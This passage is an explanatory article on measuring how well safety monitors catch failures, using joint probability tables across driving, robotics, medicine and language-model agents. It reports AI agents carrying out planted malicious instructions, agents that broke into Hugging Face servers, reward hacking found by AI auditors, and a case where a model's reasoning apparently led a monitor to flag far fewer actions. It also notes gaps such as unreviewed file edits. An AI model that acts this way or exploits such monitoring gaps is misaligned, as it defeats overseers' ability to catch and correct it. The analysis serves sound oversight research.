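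Errors also differ in severity. Guerin and colleagues note that a car misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 matters far less than one reading a stop sign as a speed limit. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) scored several monitors on all of an object detector's misses and then only on hazardous ones, such as a missed car directly ahead. Ordinary misses affected more than a third of the images, and hazardous ones only about 0.5 per cent. A decision-tree monitor caught 47 per cent of the ordinary misses but 23 per cent of the hazardous ones.

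The paper's results call for caution because Safety Gain and Residual Hazard don't add up to the same total for every monitor. For ordinary misses, the total ranges from 0.40 to 0.47, although the detector and images should be the same for each monitor. The abstract also says the paper's monitor improves safety more than its rivals do, but that monitor's Safety Gain on hazardous misses was zero.

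Tests on recorded data tend to make monitored systems look better than they are. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which simulations revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. But outcome tests can also show that a monitor helps. The survey describes a simulated test of aircraft taxiing in which a set of monitors prevented every case where a neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

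### When an accurate monitor makes things worse

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared monitored and unmonitored robots. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at many points during each attempt at a task. They could then return to any of these points and try different responses to see what an alarm at that moment could have achieved.

One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has made too little movement for too long. For one control model, the published rates give this joint table:

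| | Robot fails (1) | Robot succeeds (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (1) | 0.1206 | 0.0626 |
| Silence (0) | 0.0166 | 0.8002 |

Stopping and resetting the robot at every alarm raised the average cost of completing a task by 28 per cent, even though the table shows good results for the monitor. The monitor catches 88 per cent of failures, and two thirds of its alarms are correct. It is wrong on 7.9 per cent of attempts, while a monitor that never raises an alarm would be wrong on 13.7 per cent.

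The monitor's false alarms lost more than its correct alarms saved. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time at step 220. A correct alarm came on average at step 133, so it saved only 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets under the study's weighting. A false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to restart a task it would have completed. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones, but the monitor raised only about two correct alarms for each false one. To break even, it would have needed an FPR of about 1 per cent instead of 7.25 per cent.

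The other monitors had similar trouble. They passed 61 of 75 comparisons on five standard measures of detection and timing, but showed no clear benefit over leaving the robot alone in any of 15 comparisons. Monitors did better on a deliberately weakened robot that failed more often, where one of them reduced costs in three of six tests.

A different fallback, in which an alarm made the robot release its object, pull back and try again, also helped. It reduced the extra loss by a factor of between 3 and 13, though still not clearly below the loss from doing nothing. For the control model in the table, this manoeuvre had a reasonable chance of success at some point in 33 of 66 failures, compared with 14 if the robot carried on. In the other 33, the manoeuvre would probably have failed even with a perfectly timed alarm.

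These figures measure lost time but not harm. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it would be worth far more than 87 steps, and the same joint table might justify using the monitor. Studies of language-model agents have also found that interventions can disrupt runs that would have succeeded.

### Fault trees and shared errors

Engineers can't always test the whole system, so they may calculate its failure rate from tests of its parts. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) drew a fault tree for a simulated car with two neural networks. One detects objects, and the other detects unfamiliar images, in this case images of heavy rain. The car brakes if either network raises an alarm.

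The tree has two top events. The car fails to brake for an obstacle only if the object detector misses it and the rain detector is also silent. The car brakes for nothing if either network raises an alarm on a clear road. Each network has the usual four outcomes plus a fifth, which is failing to answer before its deadline, and the system treats a late answer as silence. Ignoring late answers, the tree gives:

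P(no braking for an obstacle) = P(object detector misses it) × P(rain detector is silent)

Yuhas and Easwaran then weighted a failure to brake three times as heavily as needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Adding the rain detector and retuning both networks cut this weighted risk from 0.634 to 0.210, a relative reduction of 67 per cent. The paper's figure of 42.3 per cent is the absolute difference between the two scores.

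Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the networks' results are independent. The rain detector would then be no more likely to raise an alarm when the object detector fails than at any other time, so it would be no better than a random alarm. Suppose the object detector misses an obstacle on 2 per cent of images and the rain detector raises no alarm on 70 per cent. The formula gives 1.4 per cent for both happening together. If the rain that causes the misses usually triggers the rain detector, it might raise no alarm on only 30 per cent of the misses, and the true figure would be 0.6 per cent. If both networks miss a grey car in fog, the rain detector might raise no alarm on 95 per cent of the misses, and the figure would be 1.9 per cent, almost as high as the 2 per cent with no monitor.

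A joint table avoids the problem if the engineer runs the component and its monitor on the same inputs and counts how often the monitor raises no alarm when the component is wrong. That count includes any tendency of the two to fail together. With several monitors, the same method shows how much their misses overlap. In the runway study, multiplying the three monitors' separate FNRs gives a predicted Residual Hazard of 0.100, close to the observed 0.105, so the monitors missed the same failures only slightly more often than they would by chance.

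Shared blind spots matter more as monitors improve. Three independent monitors that each miss 1 per cent of errors would together miss one error in a million. But if one error in a thousand is invisible to all three, they will together miss at least that share, however well they do on the rest.

Components that share hardware can also interfere with each other. In the braking study, both networks ran on one small processor, and time spent on the rain detector could make the object detector late. In the best combined design, the object detector processed smaller images than it did when running alone. Adding a monitor can therefore change the failure rate of the component it monitors, and testing the original component alone would not reveal this.

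### "Dangerous undetected" failures

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a machine-learning component and its monitor. Engineers must look for causes that could disable both and for failures that could spread from one to the other. This differs from the statistical independence in the fault tree, because a good monitor's alarms should depend strongly on the component's errors. But whatever causes those errors should not also keep the monitor from raising an alarm.

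The same standard has a category that resembles p01. The standard classifies hardware failures as safe or dangerous and as detected or undetected by automatic diagnostics. A dangerous failure is one that can prevent a safety function from working when needed. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect. It corresponds to the share of failures that a monitor catches, which is one minus the FNR.

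The similarity is limited because all four categories in the standard are kinds of failure. None of them covers the case where no failure occurs and the monitor correctly raises no alarm, so they can't be used to calculate an FPR or a misclassification rate.

The standard also counts failures per hour, and an undetected failure can persist. Suppose a backup brake develops one dangerous undetected fault per million hours and a mechanic inspects it once a year. A fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the chance that the brake doesn't work when needed is about 0.4 per cent. In a joint table, by contrast, a missed failure belongs to a single run. The hourly rates also describe random faults, such as a worn-out relay, whereas a neural network may fail every time it processes a certain kind of image. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often such images occur.

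Finally, the standard defines a "dangerous" failure by its effect on safety, while p01 includes whatever the testers chose to count as a failure. In the runway study, a box that overlapped the true runway by slightly less than the required 70 per cent counted as an error, even if it would not have endangered a landing. The Residual Hazard of 0.105 is therefore not a rate of dangerous undetected failures.

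## Tests of monitors for language models

A language model's failures are harder to define than a drone crash, because they include wrong answers, harmful replies and, for agents (models that act through software tools), actions the user never authorised. Before testers can fill in a joint table, they have to decide what counts as a run, what counts as a failure and who judges it.

### Choosing the run and the label

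Schirmer and colleagues treat each complete output as a run. Its steps can be tokens (the fragments of text a model writes one at a time), steps of reasoning or turns of a conversation. A second model scores the output's safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The label applies to the whole output. For mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini labelled each output by comparing its final answer with the correct one. For red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful replies, the labels came from ratings of whether each attack had succeeded.

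Labels based on the final answer are easy to check but don't show whether the reasoning was correct. If a model makes a mistake halfway through and still reaches the right answer, the run counts as a success, and an alarm at the faulty step counts as a false alarm.

If a run includes several attempts at the same task, it may not fit in any single cell of a joint table. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. An attempt fails if the agent carries out the planted instruction, which the benchmark checks automatically. Gao made ten attempts at each case and counted each case as one run. Of 82 cases, 44 had only safe attempts, 7 had only unsafe ones and 31 had both. In a mixed case, a monitor can raise a false alarm on one attempt and miss a failure on another. Gao counted mixed cases in both error rates, so those rates can't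 be combined into a joint table.

The problem disappears if each case gets only one attempt. Gao repeated the analysis that way with 48 cases, 14 of which ended in failure. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Monitor | Intended limit on false alarms | Caught failures | Missed failures | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5% | 5 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Text and activations | 5% | 2 | 12 | 0 | 34 |
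| Text only | 10% | 9 | 5 | 3 | 31 |
| Text and activations | 10% | 9 | 5 | 4 | 30 |

An activation probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal signals, called activations. Under the looser limit, p01 is 0.10 for both monitors. Under the stricter limit, it is 0.19 for the text monitor and 0.25 for the combined monitor. Activations didn't help here, but 14 failures are too few to rule out a benefit, and activations improved detection in two of Gao's other tests.

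The base failure rate in this table is 29 per cent. The rate rises to 46 per cent if the agent gets ten attempts and a single unsafe attempt counts as a failure of the case. With ten attempts, one activation monitor ranked the attempts well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. But at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it caught none of the failures in the 38 cases that contained one.

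### Equal error rates, different tables

Schirmer and colleagues monitored two models as they worked on problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 per cent of them and Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, solved 26 per cent. The study reports the false alarm rate (FPR), power (one minus the FNR) and detection delay. It labels a safe output 1, whereas the tables below label it 0.

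Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a power of 0.8 on both models:

| Watched model | p11 | p01 | p10 | p00 | Precision | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.810 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.592 | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.234 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

A student could reasonably rely on an unflagged answer from Haiku. For Mistral, almost every alarm would be correct, but about two in five unflagged answers would still be wrong.

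The study also gives approximate rates for two real monitors of Mistral. With the target for false alarms set near 0.3, monitors that used a separate model trained to rate reasoning steps had a power of just over 0.9. Monitors that used Mistral's own confidence in the words it was writing, which costs almost nothing to compute, had a power of about 0.5. Taking 0.3 as the false alarm rate and 0.9 and 0.5 as the powers gives:

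| Source of the score | p11 | p01 | p10 | p00 | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 0.666 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.182 | 0.152 |
| Mistral's own confidence | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.078 | 0.182 | 0.448 |

The low-compute score leaves five times as many wrong answers unflagged. It also misclassifies more runs than a rule that flags every run, which would be wrong on only 26 per cent of them. When most runs fail, the trivial baseline that a monitor has to beat is flagging every run rather than flagging none.

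Equal error rates on the two models are probably unrealistic. When Schirmer and colleagues set thresholds to limit missed failures instead, the false alarm rate was higher for Haiku than for Mistral. They link this to Haiku's larger share of correct answers, but that share can't raise the false alarm rate directly, because the rate is calculated only from correct answers. Haiku's mistakes may be harder to spot. Haiku also makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less data for setting the threshold, so the threshold has to be more cautious.

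When the simple threshold monitors caught a wrong answer, they flagged it after about half of the steps. A more elaborate monitor, which checks after each step whether the scores look more like those of failed runs than of successful ones, caught more wrong answers but much later. Detection delay is averaged over caught failures only, so a monitor that catches only blatant early mistakes could have a very short average delay.

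On harmful text, the results depended mostly on which model supplied the score. A model trained on examples from the same dataset had a power close to 1. The power of Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, stayed below 0.8 on red-teaming conversations. Converting these rates into joint tables would require knowing the share of harmful outputs in each dataset.

### A classifier for dangerous actions

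Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews actions such as shell commands before the agent takes them, and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Here the run is a single action, and the fallback is to send the agent a refusal and let it try something else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an FPR of 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The FNR was 17 per cent on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards, and 5.7 per cent on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. If 17 per cent means 9 misses in 52, the Wilson interval is 9 to 30 per cent.

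The joint table also depends on how often real actions are dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't state. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, p01 would be 0.00017 and p10 would be 0.004, so the classifier would raise about five false alarms for every dangerous action it caught. If one in 100 were dangerous, it would raise one false alarm for every two dangerous actions it caught.

False blocks add up over a session, as false alarms do over the steps of a flight. With 200 harmless actions and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is 55 per cent. This is tolerable because a block usually requires only one retry. Anthropic's software calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

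Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same classifier on deliberately vague system-administration tasks. The user's aim was clear, but the instructions left open which files or machines the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers compared the classifier's decisions on 253 actions with reference verdicts, which counted 56 per cent of the actions as dangerous. The last column below predicts the table by combining that base failure rate with Anthropic's published FNR and FPR:

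| Outcome | Count | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught failure | 27 | 0.107 | 0.466 |
| Missed failure | 115 | 0.455 | 0.095 |
| False alarm | 22 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| Correct silence | 89 | 0.352 | 0.437 |

The prediction is too low by a factor of nearly five for missed failures and about 50 for false alarms. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't regard the results as contradicting Anthropic's. Still, forecasts based on the published rates would have been very inaccurate for this kind of work.

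The observed table also shows that, on these tasks, the actions the classifier blocked were about as likely to be dangerous as those it allowed, which the FNR of 81 per cent alone doesn't show. Of the 49 actions it blocked, 55 per cent were dangerous, compared with 56 per cent of the 204 it allowed.

Some misses occurred because the classifier never reviewed the action. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without running the classifier, and agents often made such edits when the expected command was unavailable. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. Reviewing them would not have fully solved the problem, because the classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it did review and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

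Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with a classifier. Researchers replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Human review of the 116 commands the classifier allowed would have stopped only 6 of them. Because every command in the test was dangerous, a reviewer who refused everything would have scored perfectly, and the results can't provide a false alarm rate or a joint-probability table.

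Updating the watched model can change a monitor's error rates even if the workload stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined activation probes that flag prompts to a language model. Harmless updates to the model shifted the FPR at a fixed threshold, while the area under the ROC curve barely changed. Measuring the FPR on a trusted set of harmless prompts revealed most of the damaging updates. Resetting the threshold on such prompts returned the average FPR to 0.96–1.02 times its target.

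### Predicting an agent's later actions

Some guardrails try to predict an agent's future risks. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on this task. The model reads the agent's history, a proposed action and some safety rules, then predicts whether the action at a given horizon will break a rule. The first horizon is the proposed action, the second is the action after it, and so on. The tests covered up to six horizons in digital office work and three in simulated household tasks. The labels came from recordings of what the agent went on to do.

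Each entry in the resulting table is one action at one horizon, so a single recording supplies many entries that aren't independent. Each label also covers exactly one action. If an agent reads a report, drafts a summary, publishes private details and then confirms that it has finished, only the third action counts as a failure. A predictor that expects the leak one action too early gets a false alarm at the second horizon and a missed failure at the third, even though its warning would have been useful.

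In many of the tests, accuracy stayed fairly high at longer horizons while recall (the share of risky actions detected) dropped sharply. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it predicted the target action directly, and some results on household tasks recovered at the last horizon.

Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy, precision and recall without printing the values, which would have been enough to recover a joint table for each horizon. Invented figures show how the pattern can arise when 8 per cent of actions are risky:

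| Horizon | p11 | p01 | p10 | p00 | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Long | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Missed failures triple, but accuracy falls by only two points because the predictor also raises fewer false alarms. In the real tests, too, higher accuracy did not always come with higher recall. For Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, imagining the future step by step gave higher accuracy but lower recall at the sixth horizon than predicting the target action directly.

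The study also checked whether a predictor identified the right danger. Its "risk consistency" score covers every action marked as risky by the predictor or in the label, and gives the share for which the two have at least one broken rule in common. A joint table can't show this, because p11 includes correct alarms raised for the wrong reason. The reason matters when the agent has to fix the problem itself, since a warning about the wrong rule may lead to the wrong repair.

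### Acting on the predictions

Zhao and colleagues then let four agents work with no predictor, with one they could consult if they chose, and with one that could block actions. In the last arrangement, the agent had to revise each blocked action and submit it again. For the office tasks, the study scores safety adherence and task completion from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Adherence: none | Optional | Enforced | Completion: none | Optional | Enforced |
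|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced predictions raised adherence for all four agents, but completion fell for three. Runs with enforced predictions used about six times as many tokens as runs without a predictor. Adherence is a graded score with penalties for overstepping limits on tools, data and information sharing, so a score of 78.3 doesn't mean that 21.7 per cent of runs failed.

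Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for adherence in three separate sets of runs without a predictor. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor, yet its share of runs confirmed both safe and successful fell from 27.5 to 22.0 per cent. Given a change of that size, enforcement clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash in those tasks, raising its share from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent. GLM-5.3-Flash's share fell from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent.

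The most revealing test reversed the enforced predictions, so that the guardrail blocked actions the predictor considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. Reversing the running example's drone predictor in this way would make it miss 80 per cent of failures and raise an alarm on 90 per cent of successes. Anyone judging safety from that table would expect a disaster, but adherence rose in the office tasks:

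| Agent | Adherence: normal | Reversed | Completion: normal | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 90.1 | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 4.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 87.4 | 77.3 | 19.8 |

This probably happened because most proposed actions were safe, so the guardrail blocked most of the work and left the agent few chances to break rules. The formula for the residual failure rate leaves out this effect because it assumes that a false alarm is at best harmless. In a long task, however, a false alarm can prevent a later failure by keeping the agent from reaching the dangerous step. A guarded agent's safety score therefore means little without its completion score.

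A better predictor didn't reliably help either. The researchers replaced the predictions with the results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. For the next action, this should come close to a perfect joint table, within the limits of the available safety checks. Adherence was about the same as with ordinary predictions for Qwen3.5-27B (84.7) and GLM-5.3-Flash (73.8), but rose by ten points, to 82.4, for Gemini-3.7-Flash, with no loss of completion. The value of accurate predictions therefore seems to depend heavily on the agent that receives them.

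In another test, the guardrail kept its risk judgments but replaced the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's adherence rose by 3.5 points and its completion fell by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety gains don't require faithful use of a prediction's content. The test supports that claim for the explanations, but the risk judgments that decided which actions to block were still genuine. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same change lowered both scores.

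One household run shows how a correct alarm can fail to prevent harm. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent proposed pouring again, and the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. Under the maximum rule, this run would count as a caught failure, because the first alarm came before the agent poured the water.

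## Deployed systems with missing or uncertain labels

In a test, someone records how every run ends. Once a predictor is in use, its operators often learn only some of the outcomes. Which ones they learn depends on what happens after an alarm:

| Situation | Runs with an alarm (p11, p10) | Runs without an alarm (p01, p00) |
|---|---|---|
| The warning doesn't affect the outcome, and people record every outcome | Both visible | Both visible |
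| An alarm triggers an intervention | Only the sum visible | Both visible |
| People review only the alarms | Both visible | Only the sum visible |

The sums are always available, because a log of alarms is enough to calculate the alarm rate.

### Tornado forecasts in 1884

Weather forecasts are the easy case, because a forecast can't prevent a tornado. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Murphy, who had proposed the joint-distribution approach with Winkler, reviewed the episode in *The Finley Affair* (1996). These are the counts, with joint probabilities in brackets:

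| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (0.0100) | 72 (0.0257) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (0.0082) | 2,680 (0.9561) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6 per cent of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. Finley's forecasts were still very informative, since a tornado followed 28 per cent of his warnings and less than 1 per cent of his other forecasts.

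Even these labels were probably imperfect. A tornado that crossed empty country at night might go unreported, and the table would then show a correct warning as a false alarm, or a missed tornado as a correct forecast of no tornado. The choice of outcome also matters, because if Finley had been predicting deaths, a public warning could have prevented some of them by sending people to shelter.

### A sepsis alarm that prompts treatment

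Hospitals want a sepsis alarm to change what happens. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model's score reached the alarm threshold in 6,971 stays, but not in 1,709 of those with sepsis. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

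| Outcome | Stays | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caught failure (alarm, sepsis) | 843 | 0.022 |
| Missed failure (no alarm, sepsis) | 1,709 | 0.044 |
| False alarm | 6,128 | 0.159 |
| Correct silence | 29,775 | 0.774 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. It was wrong on 20 per cent of stays, three times as many as a model that never raises an alarm would get wrong.

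Treatment could make some of these labels wrong. If a doctor responds to an alarm with antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the alarm is counted as false even though it was correct. If this happened to 200 of the 6,128 patients in the false-alarm cell, the FNR would be 62 per cent instead of 67. For the FNR to be 50 per cent, treatment would have to have prevented sepsis in 866 of them, or about one in seven.

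Treatment can also create a positive label. One of the study's definitions of sepsis came from public-health surveillance criteria, which normally require a blood culture and several days of antibiotics as well as organ damage. A false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction if it prompts a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics.

The 2021 figures describe an old version of the model. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the original model ranked patients no better than chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Many of the cases it appeared to catch may have been flagged because the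 patients' records already reflected their doctors' suspicions.

If the intervention always works, operators can learn even less from the records. Suppose the running example's drone lands safely after every alarm and nobody repeats the stopped flights. The operators see crashes on 1 per cent of flights and alarms on 13.5 per cent. The FNR could then be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if every alarm was correct, to 100 per cent, if every alarm was false.

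One remedy is to run the predictor for a while before anyone acts on its output. Hospitals can do this with a new model, although doctors will still treat patients whose illness they notice themselves. Where failures do little harm, operators can instead ignore a random tenth of alarms and count each outcome from those runs ten times.

Developers of AI agents face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that when safeguards block an agent's actions, the company can learn less about how the agent would have behaved without them. OpenAI sometimes has a model continue from a point in a recorded task, while a second language model simulates the tools' responses. The company uses this method to compare models, but it could also show what a blocked agent would have done next. However, the agent may notice that the tools are fake and behave differently.

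### Auditing the silent runs

With language models, people often review only the sessions that a monitor flags. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, its monitor flags 2,000 and reviewers confirm 600 of those as failures. Then p11 is 0.0006, p10 is 0.0014 and precision is 30 per cent. The 998,000 unreviewed sessions could contain anywhere from zero to many thousands of failures.

The company then audits 3,000 of the silent sessions, chosen at random, and finds no failures. The formula for reading a zero puts the failure rate among silent sessions below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But 0.1 per cent of 998,000 is about 1,000 missed failures, so the data allow anything between these two tables:

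| | If there are no misses | If there are about 1,000 misses |
|---|---|---|
| p11 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| p01 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| p10 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| p00 | 0.9980 | 0.9970 |
| Recall | 100% | 38% |
| FPR | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The audit result hardly affects the FPR, because almost all silent sessions are successes either way, but it affects recall much more. If the auditors had found a single failure, the best estimate would have been 333 misses and a recall of 64 per cent, and recall could have been as low as 28 per cent. To show that recall is at least 90 per cent, the company would have to audit about 45,000 silent sessions without finding a failure.

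Auditors can save effort by concentrating on sessions where the monitor's score was just below the threshold. Suppose they check 2,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring silent sessions and 1,000 of the other 948,000. Each miss they find then counts as 25 in the high-scoring group and 948 in the rest. If they find 10 misses in the high-scoring group and none in the rest, they estimate 250 misses in total. If most misses are near the threshold, this estimate is probably more accurate than one from a simple random sample. But finding no misses among the 1,000 low-scoring sessions is still consistent with about 2,800 misses in that group, and those would be the failures the monitor is worst at detecting.

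### Correcting for selective checking

If people check more alarms than silences, the checked runs are a biased sample. Begg and Greenes (1983) dealt with this problem in medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients with a positive screening result. Their *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* uses the checked runs only to estimate how often each prediction is right, then multiplies by how often the predictor makes it:

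p11 = alarm rate × share of checked alarms that are failures

p01 = (1 − alarm rate) × share of checked silences that are failures

For example, suppose a monitor with the running example's error rates watches 1,000 agent sessions. Reviewers check all 135 alarms and a random fifth of the 865 silences:

| | Checked | Failures found | Estimated failures in all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 135 | 40 | 40 |
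| Silence | 173 | 2 | 10 |

Calculated from only the checked sessions, the FNR would be 2 in 42, or about 5 per cent, and the FPR would be 95 in 266, or about 36 per cent. The correction gives the true values, an FNR of 20 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent. Selective checking had made the monitor appear to miss a much smaller share of failures, and flag a much larger share of successes, than it actually did.

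The method assumes that, among runs with the same prediction, the decision to check doesn't depend on the true outcome. That is often false. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that uses people's reactions to find conversations where a model may have done something wrong. This is a sensible way to discover new kinds of failure, but the conversations it finds are not typical. Suppose users complain about 65 of the 865 silent sessions, and reviewers check only those and find 6 of the 10 missed failures. The formula would then give 80 misses instead of 10, and an FNR of 67 per cent.

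Begg and Greenes also allow separate corrections within groups, such as sessions with and without complaints. Reviewers then have to check some sessions without complaints too, or they can't estimate how many failures users didn't notice.

### Errors by the judge

So far, the people checking a run have always reached the right verdict. Real judges make mistakes, and when failures are rare, a judge's false accusations can swamp the missed-failure cell. Suppose a judge recognises 90 per cent of failures (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of successes (its specificity), and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. Applied to the running example, it gives:

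| Cell | True value | Value according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| p11 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| p01 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| p10 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| p00 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The judge wrongly labels as failures 5 per cent of the many cases where the predictor correctly predicted no failure. This makes the measured p01 five times its true value, so the FNR appears to be 56 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, showed how to correct a measured rate if the judge's own error rates are available. The measured failure rate is a mixture of correctly labelled failures and wrongly labelled successes. Solving for the true rate gives:

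true failure rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge labels 9.25 per cent of runs as failures. The correction gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.05, which is the true base failure rate. Applying it separately to the runs with and without an alarm recovers all four cells.

When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed specificity. If the true specificity is 95 per cent, an engineer who assumes 94 per cent will get a corrected p01 of zero instead of 0.01, and one who assumes 96 per cent will get 0.02.

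*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' work. It also gives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which can be the main source of error. Suppose the judge above labels 10,000 runs, and its error rates come from a test on 200 known failures and 200 known successes. The 95 per cent interval for the base failure rate is then about 1.5 to 8.5 per cent. Labelling more runs would hardly narrow this interval, but testing the judge on 2,000 known successes instead of 200 would narrow it to about 3.7 to 6.3 per cent.

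Developers use model judges because people can't read everything. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that had broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. It reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40 per cent. If people checked each of the judge's accusations, they would remove most of the false ones, and the remaining errors would mainly be failures that the judge missed.

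Those misses cause the most trouble when the judge tends to miss the same failures as the monitor. If a judge recognised every failure the monitor caught but only half of those it missed, the running example's FNR would appear to be 11 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen formula could not correct this without a separate sensitivity for silent runs. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) gives a METR figure that suggests how such shared errors might arise. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. The model's justifications may have misled the monitor, and they could mislead a judge too.

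### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company uses on its own agents. Activation probes screen the traffic using little compute, a language model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the post, says OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

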